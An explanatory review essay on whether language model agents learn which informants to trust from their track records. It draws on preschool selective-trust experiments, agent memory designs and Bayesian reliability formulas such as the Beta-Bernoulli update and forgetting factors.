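# Do language model agents learn which informants to trust from their track records?

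## What it would mean for an agent to learn whom to trust

Selective trust means relying more on some informants than on others because of evidence about them. Suppose an AI agent has consulted two advisers on each of twenty tasks and learned afterwards how each task turned out. One adviser was right 18 times and the other 10. Now they disagree about a new question, and the agent cannot check the answer itself. An agent that had learned from the twenty tasks would favour the adviser who was right 18 times, and would favour the other if their records were swapped. Psychologists first studied choices of this kind in preschool children, who tend to prefer informants who have been right before. Researchers now give similar choices to agents built on large language models.

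An informant here is any source that makes claims to the agent, such as a person, another agent, a software tool, or a document. Its track record is its past claims and any evidence about whether each was right.

The numbers in the example come from an experiment in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026). It is set in an invented river village where two informants, Oren and Teo, each forecast the river's level once a week, with only two possible answers. Every prompt (the text given to the model) contains a twenty-week log of each forecast and the real outcome. One informant is right in 18 weeks and the other in 10, about what guessing would produce. One of them then endorses an explanation of a local event, such as that the goat pens on the east bank cause a recurring summer fever, and the model rates how likely the explanation is to be true. The prompt never reveals the real cause.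 The experiment also swaps which name has the better record, so if the model gives the same explanation a higher rating when the better forecaster endorses it, the record is the most likely reason.

A large language model is a neural network that has learned patterns from a great deal of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. On its own, it stops after responding. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt as it works through a task of several steps, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents. Developers build an agent by wrapping a model in ordinary software, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaffolding. Typically this software sends the model a text, reads the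 reply, carries out any action requested in it (such as a web search or a message to another agent), adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Much of an agent's information about its job therefore comes from claims made by others, such as search results, a customer's account of events or another agent's summary.

### Where an agent could keep what it learns

A human who had worked with the two advisers would remember how they had done, but a language model has no such memory by default. *AI Meets Brain*, a survey of memory research by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), explains that each call to the model is independent of the one before, and nothing persists unless something outside the call preserves it. The survey describes three places where a model can hold information, and a track record could in principle be stored in any of them.

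The simplest is the context window, the text that the model can process at one time. If all twenty tasks take place in a single conversation, or if somebody pastes a log of them into the prompt, the model can read the record directly. Guan's experiment works this way. Context windows have grown very long, but Liang and colleagues point out that models attend more to the beginning and end of the window and more easily overlook the middle. This is probably a small problem for a tidy table of twenty rows, but it could be a serious one when the record is scattered over hours of conversation and an adviser's worst mistake is somewhere in the middle.

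An agent can also write things down in a memory that outlasts the session. In one commercial product, documented in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, each session starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent built up disappears when the session ends. To carry something over, the developer attaches a memory store, a collection of text documents that the agent reads and edits like any other files. Because this memory is just text, it has no effect on a decision until it comes back into the context window.

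Someone also has to decide what goes into the store. After twenty tasks, an agent's notes might contain every recommendation the two advisers made but not which ones worked out. *Σ-Mem* (2026), which proposes a memory system for teams of agents, separates memory of "what happened" from memory of "who can be trusted, and when". Replaying or summarising old conversations provides the first but may never reveal the second. The paper instead uses a reliability memory, a store outside the model's text that keeps an estimate of each informant's accuracy and updates it as outcomes come in. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another survey, adds a test for any store of this kind, which is whether a stored item improves the agent's later behaviour or the agent merely recalls it.

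Last, there are the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts them, but ordinary use afterwards does not change them. Developers could in principle train an informant's record into the weights. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) showed that further training can make a model absorb more from a source whose earlier statements proved correct. Working agents still rarely store experience this way. *Route to Remember* (2026) trains a user's memory into weights instead of keeping it in text files, and finds that such a memory handles recent material well but loses older facts and cannot detect when a fact was never recorded. The last weakness would be a particular problem for trust, since an agent needs to know when it has no history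 with an adviser.

Most experiments on selective trust in language models test learning within the context window or through a memory carried between sessions, and leave the weights fixed. The weights still affect the results, because they hold any general habits the model acquired in training about how to treat a good or bad record, along with opinions about real newspapers, professions and institutions. Guan used invented villagers for this reason. The model cannot have encountered Oren or Teo in training, so any opinion it forms of them must come from the prompt.

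### Grounds for trusting an informant

A track record is only one reason to believe an informant. An agent may also respond to competence cues, which are other signs of knowledge, such as a professional title, a confident tone, or a description of the method used. It may also respond to stated intent, meaning what it is told about an informant's aims or honesty, such as a note that one adviser earns a commission on sales.

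In practice these grounds occur together, and a good experiment has to separate them. In some versions of Guan's prompt, the forecaster says the forecasts come from reading a marked post in the water. In others the forecaster credits a river spirit or gives no explanation. The log of hits and misses is the same in every version, and the prompt offers no evidence that either method works. If the model's trust changes between versions, the change is due to the explanation rather than the record.

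Cues and declarations are weak evidence because anyone can produce them. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) study how agents respond when a user insists that they are wrong. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, they argue that claims about oneself take no effort to make and carry little information when speaker and listener may want different things. On their account, a vigilant agent should give no weight to a user's claim of expertise if it cannot verify the claim and the user has no established record of reliability. The exception for users with a record matters because eighteen correct answers out of twenty are much harder to fake than a job title, although an informant can get a misleadingly high score by answering only easy questions.

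The idea of vigilance comes from *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), which argues that humans depend so heavily on what others tell them that they need mental mechanisms, which it calls epistemic vigilance, to guard against accidental or deliberate misinformation. For an agent, this can be taken as the capacity to judge whether a claim and its source deserve belief. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust, but it is not the same as suspicion. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowded street, where people walk close to strangers without worry because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going. An agent that rejected every claim would fail by this standard, as would one that accepted every claim. Basta and colleagues therefore challenge their agents both when the user is right and when the user is wrong, since counting only refusals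 would give a high score to an agent that is merely stubborn.

An agent can be vigilant about the content of a claim or about its source. It checks content by asking whether the claim fits what it already knows. In the opening example, the agent cannot check the answer, so it has to judge the source. Sperber and colleagues set two conditions for a reliable informant. The informant must be competent, meaning that it has genuine information on the matter, and benevolent, meaning that it intends to share that information with this particular audience. They regard benevolence as the greater problem, because other people are generally mistaken no more often than we are, but their interests rarely match ours exactly.

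A bare count of right and wrong answers does not separate the two conditions. The adviser who was right 10 times may have guessed every time, or may have known all 20 answers and lied on the 10 occasions when lying was advantageous. The score is the same, but the agent should respond differently. If the adviser was guessing, the agent should look for help elsewhere. If the adviser was lying, the agent should ask what the adviser stands to gain this time, and might rely on the answer if lying would gain the adviser nothing. The adviser with 18 correct answers could also be deceptive, since someone planning a single large deception has good reason to be accurate beforehand. An adviser's stated intent can therefore be informative even when the record is long, provided that the agent has some reason to believe the statement.

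Competence and benevolence also vary with the topic and the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of a woman who is generally reliable about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. They add that adjusting trust this finely takes mental effort, and that people often rely on a general impression of the person instead. Experiments with language models also raise the question of how far a good record in one field should count in another. Guan's villagers, for example, earn their record on river levels and then speak about the causes of fevers.

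### From a record to a decision

Words like "trust" and "belief" may not apply to software in their usual sense. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that philosophers dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs in the way that humans do, and they propose to judge such systems by what they do and the effects they have. The experiments use much the same approach. An agent's "belief" is the probability it states or the option it picks. Its "trust" is behaviour that depends on a partner's history, and does not imply any feeling.

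Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, gives the most explicit version of this definition. Chen's agents play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. An agent that stops checking is therefore taking a risk on its teammate, and this shows in its behavior whatever it writes about its teammates. Because some models check a lot and others very little regardless of whom they are playing with, Chen compares each model with a memoryless baseline, which is the same model playing the same game with nothing carried over from earlier games. Chen counts only the difference from this baseline as trust.

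To make a good decision from a track record, an agent must notice the record, remember it, let it change what it believes, and act well on that belief. Any of these steps can fail while the others work, and an observer who only sees the agent follow the worse adviser can't tell which one failed. A single good choice is also weak evidence that the agent used the record, since an agent that always sided with whichever adviser spoke first would pick the better one about half the time.

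An agent can easily notice whether an adviser was right when a log lists each forecast beside its outcome. In ordinary work, the outcome may arrive days after the adviser's claim, from a different source that doesn't mention the adviser, so the agent has to connect the two. Chen's game includes this difficulty. Four agents each hold one part of a password, and an agent sees which teammates have endorsed an answer to a puzzle but never sees the answer itself. Nobody tells the agent when a teammate was wrong, so it has to infer this from a conflict between endorsements or from the death of a player who volunteered a false password.

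The agent can still lose what it has noticed. The session may end before it writes anything down, or it may reduce twenty outcomes to a note that both advisers were helpful. An experiment that prints the whole record in the prompt does not test whether the agent can keep such a record itself. Success there shows that a model can use a record that someone else has kept.

The step from record to belief is the least obvious of the four. An agent might know which informant has the better record and still not favour that informant. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, treat this as an open question and measure the two things separately. To test identification, they ask the model which of two conflicting sources has been more reliable. In a separate request, where the model cannot see its earlier reply, they ask which source's report it supports. To test influence, they then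 swap the two sources' histories and check whether that choice changes. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) examines a similar distinction in agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly, between forming useful estimates of trust from earlier negotiations and using those estimates to get better outcomes.

How an agent should act on advice depends on the harm a mistake would do and the effort of checking, as well as on how likely the advice is to be right. Suppose an agent correctly judges that the adviser with 18 right answers is probably right again. If a mistake would do little harm, the agent should follow the advice. If a mistake would wipe out a customer's account and a check takes ten seconds, it should check, however good the adviser's record. Calibrated reliance means following, checking or ignoring an informant as its reliability and these consequences warrant. Caution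 can do harm too. In Chen's game, if no agent volunteers a password in a round, the rules eliminate one agent at random, so a team that keeps checking forever still loses its members.

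## Experiments with children who choose between informants

An experimenter can test whether people use track records by having them watch two informants build up different records and then disagree. Developmental psychologists have tested preschool children this way since the early 2000s. Three- and four-year-olds are suitable because they already know the names of common objects, so they can tell when an adult gets one wrong, and they still have many names to learn from other people.

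### The two-informant procedure

In the version of the experiment in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), the child watches a film of two women at a table, in shirts of different colours. A man puts a familiar object, such as a brush, between them and asks each woman for its name. One says it is a brush and the other says it is a plate. He repeats this with three more objects. After each object, the experimenter pauses the film and asks the child for the right name, to check that the child noticed the mistake.

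Then the man brings out something the child cannot name, such as a sprinkler attachment. Before either woman speaks, the experimenter asks the child which of them to ask about it (the "ask" question). One woman then calls the object a dax, the other calls it a wug, and the experimenter asks the child which it is (the "endorse" question). These two questions measure influence. To measure identification, the child must also say which woman was not very good at answering.

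Because the new names are invented, the child's only reason to prefer one is the women's record of accuracy. The woman in pink makes the mistakes for half the children and the woman in yellow for the other half, so a preference for pink shirts cannot explain the result. A child who ignored the record would pick the more accurate woman about half the time.

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, gave an early form of the task to three- and four-year-olds. Children who correctly identified the reliable or the unreliable speaker in both of two tasks then preferred new names from the speaker who had been right. A year later Koenig and Harris found the preference in four-year-olds but not in three-year-olds. Pasquini and colleagues thought the younger children might have trouble telling the speakers apart, so they referred to each woman by the colour of her shirt, kept both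 women in the same seats, and showed four familiar objects instead of three. With these changes, three-year-olds endorsed the accurate woman's names on 67% of trials, and four-year-olds on 88%. Children can evidently fail this task because they lose track of who said what, not only because they are indifferent to accuracy.

### How children count mistakes

Few real informants are always right or always wrong, so Pasquini and colleagues also varied how often each woman made a mistake. They tested 41 children in a first experiment and 57 in a second. The table shows the share of trials on which children endorsed the name given by the more accurate woman.

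| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, first experiment | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 0%, second experiment | 55% | 69% |
| 75% and 25% | 51% | 62% |

The three-year-olds did better than chance only when one woman had a perfect record. Pasquini and colleagues infer that children of this age trust everyone at first and stop trusting a person after a single mistake. If both women had made mistakes, a child who did this would have no basis for choosing between them, even if one had been wrong once and the other every time.

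The four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every combination. In the first experiment, they could have done this with two simple rules, trusting anyone who is always right and distrusting anyone who is always wrong. Neither rule helps when one woman is right three times out of four and the other is right once. In that case, the four-year-olds still endorsed the more accurate woman slightly more often than chance, but they showed no preference when choosing whom to ask.

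These results fit a child who counts mistakes, but they also fit one who tracks the proportion of mistakes. To separate the two, Pasquini and colleagues suggest comparing a speaker who was right four times out of eight with a speaker who was wrong four times out of four. Both have made four mistakes, so a child who only counts mistakes would be indifferent, while a child who tracks proportions would prefer the speaker who was right half the time. (An ideal learner would also take account of how long each record is.)

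When one woman was right 75% of the time and another 25%, three-year-olds correctly answered 68% of the questions about who was good at naming, clearly above chance, yet they endorsed the better woman's names only 51% of the time. This mismatch surprised Pasquini and colleagues. The children seem to have recognized who was more accurate without using that to decide whose names to accept, but the result could also be noise, since it comes from 22 children.

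Children who prefer the more accurate of two speakers might be drawn to the accurate one, or might only be avoiding the inaccurate one. *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy* (2009) tested these possibilities with 131 three- and four-year-olds by pairing a neutral speaker, who pointed out objects without naming them, with either an accurate or an inaccurate speaker. Four-year-olds were selective in both pairings, so they seem to credit right answers as well as penalise wrong ones.

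Children's wariness of inaccurate speakers also depends on having someone else to turn to. *In the absence of conflicting testimony young children trust inaccurate informants* reports three experiments with 182 three- and four-year-olds. When a speaker with a history of mistakes appeared alone, children tended to accept what the speaker told them. The standard procedure always includes a more accurate speaker, so it may make children look warier than they are.

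### Memory, familiarity and accent

All of these children chose within minutes of seeing the mistakes. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, tested 44 children immediately, a day later and a week later, with no further evidence about accuracy in between. Three-year-olds endorsed the accurate woman's names on 78% of trials at first, 71% after a day and 67% after a week. Four-year-olds did so on 80%, 83% and 78%. Each session included questions about which woman was better, which might have served as reminders, so Corriveau and Harris left those questions until the very end in a second experiment with 42 children. The preference still lasted the week.

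In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) showed 61 children films of a teacher they knew and a teacher they did not. Before seeing any evidence of accuracy, children in each age group (three, four and five) preferred the familiar teacher. Half of the children then watched the familiar teacher name four common objects correctly while the unfamiliar teacher got all four wrong, and the other half saw the reverse.

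The difference between the two halves is a history-swap effect, which is how far choices shift when two informants exchange records and nothing else changes. Three-year-olds endorsed the familiar teacher's names 61% of the time if she had been right and 57% if she had been wrong, an effect of 4 percentage points. The figures were 93% and 52% for four-year-olds, an effect of 41 points, and 88% and 15% for five-year-olds, an effect of 73 points. Each group had only about ten children, but the effect increased greatly with age.

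The younger children's memories also shifted in their teacher's favour. When she had been the one making mistakes, three-year-olds correctly answered 67% of the questions about who was good at naming when asked straight afterwards, but only 27% after four more trials. Corriveau and Harris suggest that children misremember events that do not fit what they already think of a person.

Accuracy seems to outweigh accent more easily than it outweighs familiarity. Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) showed 72 four-year-olds one speaker with a native accent and one with a foreign accent. The children endorsed names from whichever speaker had been more accurate, whether the two had been right 100% and 0% of the time or 75% and 25%.

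Reviews of the wider literature found similar results. *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019) collected effect sizes, which express the strength of a preference in standard deviations. (By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.) The median effect size for endorsing the more accurate informant was 0.61 at age three and 0.96 at age four. It fell to −0.17, meaning no preference for the accurate informant, when the informants also differed in some social respect. Age probably explains part of that drop. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) reports three meta-analyses covering 51 studies of children aged three to six. Children aged four to six favoured a knowledgeable informant over an ignorant one with more appealing social characteristics, but three-year-olds did not.

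### What children take a record to mean

A bare count leaves out how an informant came to be right or wrong, and from about four children begin to allow for this.

Einav and Robinson (2011), in *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, gave children two informants with perfect records. The Association for Psychological Science's *Four Year Olds Know That Being Right is Not Enough* describes the game. Two puppets named every animal correctly, but one always relied on help from a third character, Ted. After Ted left, the experimenter showed the child a picture of a mongoose and asked which puppet could say what it was. Three-year-olds chose the two puppets equally often. Four- and five-year-olds were more likely to choose the puppet that had managed without help, which accuracy alone cannot explain because both puppets had always been right.

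Children can also excuse mistakes. In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed* (Nurmsoo and Robinson, 2009), 67 children played a guessing game with a monkey puppet. The experimenter hid one of two toys in a tunnel. Some pairs differed only in colour, so a player had to look inside to know which toy it was, and other pairs differed only in hardness, so a player had to feel it. Every child saw the puppet guess wrong three times. For some children, the puppet lacked the information it needed, because it had only felt the toy when the pair differed in colour, or only looked at it when the pair differed in hardness. For the others, the puppet had all the information it needed and still guessed wrong.

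Next, the child got the useless kind of access and made a guess, and the puppet got the useful kind and contradicted the child. Of the 35 children who had seen excusable mistakes, 25 believed the puppet on both trials. Of the 32 who had seen inexplicable mistakes, 11 did so, which is about as many as would be expected if the children had ignored the puppet and guessed. *When do children learn from unreliable speakers?* (Robinson and Nurmsoo, 2009) reports a similar game with 97 children, who also took into account whether a puppet's mistakes came from false beliefs.

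However, children made no such allowance when the task was to name objects. In Nurmsoo and Robinson's *Identifying unreliable informants* (2009), one speaker named familiar objects correctly and the other got them wrong while wearing a blindfold. The blindfold then came off, and both speakers named a new object. Four- and five-year-olds still preferred the speaker who had been right, about as strongly as when the other speaker had no excuse.

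The children's choice is defensible, because they had not yet seen how the blindfolded speaker did without the blindfold. A second experiment, with 148 children, addressed this by having both speakers give wrong answers, one with a blindfold and the other without. Even six- and seven-year-olds showed no preference, although 82% of that age group explained the blindfolded speaker's mistakes by saying the speaker could not see. In a third experiment, both speakers first gave a correct answer without a blindfold, and children still showed no preference.

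The children in these experiments understood the speaker's excuse but did not take it into account when choosing whom to believe. Nurmsoo and Robinson suggest that children may be stricter about names because a wrong name, unlike a wrong guess about one hidden toy, would go on misleading them. The films may also have lacked the social cues that prompt children to think about what a speaker knows. In addition, a child who rejected the puppet's answer in the tunnel game could only guess, while the naming game always offered a second speaker.

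Children also have to decide whether an informant's record on one topic applies to others. Koenig and Jaswal, in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, taught 32 three- and four-year-olds that one informant knew more about dogs than another, and tested whether they would expect her to know more about unrelated things too. Hermes and colleagues (2018), in *Developmental Science*, summarise Koenig and Jaswal's results as showing that, outside an informant's own field, children avoid someone who has proved incompetent but do not prefer an expert to a neutral person.

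An informant can also keep a perfect record by speaking only in tautologies, which are always true. In an experiment from *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character did this while another made informative statements that the children could not check. Children preferred to learn from the informative character on some measures at age four and on all of them at five. This preference is reasonable, since tautologies are no evidence of knowledge, but it also means that children will favour an informant whose accuracy they could not test.

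Children also favor confident speakers, unless they know the speaker has been wrong before. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, preschoolers with no other information sided with a confident speaker on 58.8% of trials. That fell to about 40% when the confident speaker had earlier been wrong about familiar animals. Confidence is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that the informant sounds sure when right and unsure when wrong. If two informants are equally accurate, the better calibrated one is more useful because a listener can tell which answers to accept.

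### One informant over many rounds

In the naming experiments, the child sees the informants' full records before choosing between them. With most acquaintances, trust has to change while the record is still growing. Ronfard and Lane (2016), in *Preschoolers Continually Adjust Their Epistemic Trust*, used a game in which an informant looked into two cups and said which one held a sticker. The child guessed, then saw where the sticker was. The 120 children, aged four to seven, played four rounds, and the informant was wrong in one of the first three. Children adjusted their trust as they learned more about her accuracy.

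*Updating trust*, by Bhatti, Lane and Ronfard (2024), extended the game to 11 rounds and added a step beforehand in which children aged four to eight heard that the informant was either honest or dishonest. The materials that Bhatti and colleagues posted in 2022 as *Updating Trust (Study 1)* also describe a group that heard nothing about her. In the first study, with 201 children, she was wrong in the first five rounds and right in the last six. In the second, with 144 children, she was again right 55% of the time, but her right and wrong answers came in a less predictable order.

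The informant's reputation for honesty strongly affected children's trust in the earliest rounds, when they had nothing else to go on. After that, its effect depended on how informative their own experience was. When the informant's answers followed no clear pattern, only children of about seven and older fell back on her reputation. Children seem to start combining the two sources, and giving reputation more weight when experience is unclear, years after they start to prefer accurate speakers.

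Distrust is harder to interpret in this game than in the naming task. There are only two cups, so an informant who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right if the child picks the cup she doesn't indicate. A child who always picks that cup no longer believes the informant but may still be using what she says. A child who thought the informant's claims were worthless would ignore them and choose at random.

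### Do children judge the speaker or just stop listening?

Researchers disagree about why children are less willing to learn from a woman who has called a spoon a duck. One view is that they ascribe a trait to her, such as knowing little about names or not trying to help, and so expect her to be wrong again. A more modest explanation is that they find her behavior odd and pay less attention to what she says next, without forming any view of her knowledge. Nurmsoo and Robinson raise a third possibility, that children learn to ignore her as people can learn to ignore a speaking clock that has been wrong, without any idea of what is going on inside it. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* also discusses the mechanism.

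Inattention cannot easily explain all of the results. Children choose whom to ask before either woman has said anything about the new object, so they cannot just have missed what one of them said. Nurmsoo and Robinson had children repeat both new words before choosing, which shows that they had heard both. The preference also lasts for a week, so children must remember something about the person. In Einav and Robinson's game, four- and five-year-olds distinguished between the two puppets even though neither said anything odd.

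The case for trait ascription also has gaps. If children thought about what speakers know, they should have excused the blindfolded speaker, especially since so many could explain her mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether children understood false beliefs, by asking what someone who had not looked inside a crayon box full of candles would expect to find there. Eighteen children got every such question wrong, yet as a group they still preferred the better informant whenever one of the women had a perfect record. To do this, they apparently did not need to understand that a speaker can sincerely believe something false. Pasquini and colleagues add that their test was hard and may have missed some understanding, since even the four-year-olds scored no better than chance.

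Even when people infer traits from an informant's record, they can infer different ones from the same record. Ronfard and Lane (2019), in *Children's and adults' trust in and impressions of inaccurate informants*, had children and adults play with an informant who was wrong on every trial. Both groups quickly stopped trusting her. Children came to think her slightly less smart and less nice. Adults also thought her less nice but rated her as smarter than before, because almost all of them decided she was misleading them on purpose. Since both groups lost trust in her, their choices alone could not have revealed this difference.

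Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) propose a dual-process account in which children have both quick rules of thumb and slower, more rational inference. As evidence of rules of thumb, they note that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice. As evidence of inference, they cite a finding that children from age three, after meeting one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them, went to the right person for each job. *Children's Selective Trust in the Perspectives of Dual-Process Model* lists several possible rules of thumb, including trusting people in general, trusting whoever seems better, and associating a person with surface features of their past behaviour.

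This account is consistent with the conflicting results on excuses, since a child might reason about what the puppet knew in the tunnel game and use a quick rule in the naming game. Its weakness is that almost any result can be attributed to either process after the fact. It would be more convincing if it predicted which situations prompt children to reason.

Selective trust may not be a single ability at all. *Savvy or haphazard?* compared how 176 children aged three to six performed on three types of selective learning task and found that their scores were mostly uncorrelated. Either the tasks tap different skills, or they measure each child too unreliably to show a common one. In both cases, success on one task is poor evidence of success on another, so anyone borrowing these experiments for language models would need to test separately whether a model:

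- can say which of two informants has the better record, and whether it then asks and believes that informant;
- distinguishes a mostly right informant from a mostly wrong one when neither has a perfect record, and tracks proportions instead of counting mistakes;
- stays wary of an unreliable informant when nobody is there to contradict it;
- keeps its preference after a delay, without a reminder of the record;
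- gives up a familiar or favoured source that turns out to be less accurate;
- discounts right answers that came from someone else, and excuses mistakes made without access to the facts;
- limits what it concludes from a record, good or bad, to the topics where the informant earned it;
- lets a record of mistakes override a confident tone, and notices when an informant's confidence tracks its accuracy;
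- adjusts its trust round by round, restores it when an informant improves, and weighs reputation against experience;
- goes back and doubts a claim it has already accepted when it later learns that the source is unreliable.

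## How much a track record should count

To judge whether a model gives a track record too much or too little weight, an experimenter needs to know how much it deserves. Probability theory gives the exact weight for a very simple informant. Most of the difficulty comes from how real informants differ from that one.

### From a count to a probability

The simple informant has the same probability p of being right on every question, and each answer is independent of the others. The agent does not know p, so before it sees any outcomes, it treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior).

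If the agent knew p, the probability of a particular sequence of s right answers and n − s wrong ones would be pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, tells the agent to multiply its prior by this quantity and rescale the result so that the total probability is 1. The outcome is a curve called the beta distribution, which shows how likely each value of p now is. To predict the next answer, the agent averages p over the curve (both integrals run from 0 to 1):

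expected accuracy = ∫ pˢ⁺¹(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ dp = (s + 1)/(n + 2)

In effect, the agent adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real count. An informant with no record gets an estimated reliability of 1/2, and a single right answer raises that to 2/3. This is the Beta-Bernoulli update, since a trial with two outcomes and a fixed probability is a Bernoulli trial. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) point out in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that the distribution over the informant's reliability remains a beta distribution after each new outcome, so the agent only has to store two numbers.

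The formula also accounts for the length of a record. Pasquini and colleagues' preschoolers saw each woman name only four objects. A woman who got all four right has an expected accuracy of 0.83, against 0.17 for one who got none right. For women who got three and one right, the estimates are 0.67 and 0.33. Even an ideal learner should be less sure whom to prefer when the scores are three and one, so the four-year-olds' weaker preference there does not necessarily mean they failed to keep count.

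*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses this formula to rate online traders. A trader with seven good reports and one bad one gets a score of 0.8. A report can be partly good and partly bad, and the method adds up reports from different buyers. It can also discount a report according to the reputation of whoever made it. Ten good reports from a source whose own record is 18 good and 2 bad count as about 4.3, and reports from a source with no record count for nothing. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* adapts the method to language models. After each negotiation, the model counts the good and bad things it saw each counterpart do, and ordinary software turns the counts into a trust score and keeps a record of each counterpart's reliability.

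### The opening example

The adviser who was right 18 times out of 20 has an expected accuracy of 19/22, or 0.864. The adviser who was right 10 times has 11/22, or 0.5.

Suppose that one of them endorses a yes-or-no claim that the agent thinks is 50% likely to be true, and that each adviser is as likely to endorse a false claim as to reject a true one. The better adviser's endorsement should then raise the agent's belief to about 86%, while the other's should leave it at 50%. The source contrast is the agent's belief in a claim when the better adviser endorses it, minus its belief when the other does. The ideal contrast here is about 36 percentage points, a benchmark for the contrasts that Guan measured in language models.

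The benchmark depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The better adviser's endorsement multiplies these odds by 0.864/0.136, or about 6.3, while the other adviser's leaves them unchanged.

| Belief before the endorsement | After the better adviser endorses | After the other adviser endorses | Ideal source contrast |
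|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| 20% | 61% | 20% | 41 points |
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
| 80% | 96% | 80% | 16 points |

An agent may also have firmer expectations about informants than a uniform prior implies. If those expectations carry as much weight as m earlier observations, the ideal contrast for an even claim is 8/(20 + m), where the uniform prior has m = 2. With m = 10 the contrast falls to 27 points, which would be reasonable for an agent that has met many advisers and found them similar. A contrast of 5 points would require m = 140, so an agent would need a great deal of experience to justify responding so little to twenty outcomes.

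### Several informants at once

When informants disagree, the agent multiplies the odds by the factor of each informant who endorses the claim and divides by the factor of each who rejects it. In the opening example, the weaker adviser's factor is 1, so that adviser's disagreement leaves belief at 86%. An adviser with 14 right answers out of 20 would have a factor of about 2.1 and would lower belief to 75% by disagreeing. Two such advisers would lower it to 58%, and three to 39%. Several mediocre informants can therefore rightly outvote a good one, but only if they reached their answers separately.

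*Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) works out how much informants' agreement should count when their evidence is not independent. An experimenter fills a bag from one of two urns. Five-sixths of the balls in the red urn are red, and five-sixths of those in the blue urn are blue. Three informants say that the bag came from the red urn, but you draw a blue ball. If each informant drew a separate ball and answered from that ball alone, you should be about 96% sure of the red urn. If all three looked at the same ball, their answers count as one red ball, which your blue ball cancels, so you should be 50% sure. If each drew a separate ball but heard the earlier answers before speaking, you should be somewhere between 50% and 96% sure, because the later informants may have ignored what they drew.

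In experiments by Whalen and colleagues, people discounted agreement from a single shared observation. They did not clearly discount informants who had heard one another until the last experiment, which was designed to increase the difference an ideal reasoner would show.

Track records can reveal this kind of dependence. If two informants each make two mistakes in twenty weeks, the mistakes will fall in the same two weeks by chance only once in 190 times. If they do, one informant may be copying the other, or those weeks may have been unusually hard to forecast. Either way, their agreement is weaker evidence than multiplying their factors would suggest, and an agent that keeps only their totals cannot detect the overlap.

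### Informants who change

The totals also don't show the order of the mistakes. An adviser who was wrong for two weeks and then right for eighteen gets 0.864, the same as one who was right for eighteen weeks and then wrong for two. This is correct if each adviser's accuracy is fixed, since the order then carries no information. But if accuracy can change over time, the first adviser appears to have improved and the second may be getting less reliable.

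A common remedy, which Jøsang and Ismail include in their system, is a forgetting factor. Each time a new outcome arrives, the agent multiplies the weight of all older ones by a number below 1. With a factor of 0.9, the adviser whose mistakes came first gets 0.88 and the one whose mistakes came last gets 0.73. With a lower factor, the agent responds faster to new outcomes. ElSalamouny and colleagues give the example of five successes followed by a failure. Plain counting still gives a 0.75 probability of success, but a factor of 0.5 lowers it to just under one half.

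An agent that gives less weight to older observations can never become very sure of any informant. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, even an endless record carries no more weight than ten fresh observations, so the estimate for an informant who is never wrong cannot rise above 11/12, or about 92%. ElSalamouny and colleagues add that discounting the past is a mistake when an informant's accuracy is fixed, and that the literature offers little guidance on choosing the factor.

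A more principled approach is to ask whether the informant has changed. For the adviser who was right eighteen times and then wrong twice, the agent can compare two explanations, one in which the adviser's accuracy was fixed and one in which it changed after week 18. With uniform priors on each accuracy, the sequence is 70 times more probable under the second. If the agent had initially considered a change at that point 70 times less likely than no change, the two explanations would now be equally likely. Its estimate of the adviser's current accuracy would then be about 56%, midway between the 86% estimated from the whole record and the 25% estimated from the last two weeks alone.

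ElSalamouny and colleagues use hidden Markov models to handle repeated changes in an informant's accuracy. The informant moves between unseen states, each with its own accuracy, and the agent infers the current state from the outcomes. In one of their examples, one state mostly produces successes and has a 1% chance of ending at each step. Another is less stable and produces failures 95% of the time. A few failures in a row should then lower trust sharply, and a few successes should restore it.

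### Records from other topics

So far, the new question has been of the same kind as those in the track record. The benchmark in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) includes a scenario in which an agent assigns jobs in several domains to a partner whose performance in one domain is no evidence about performance in another. A record in one domain, however long, should then count for nothing when the agent assigns a job in another.

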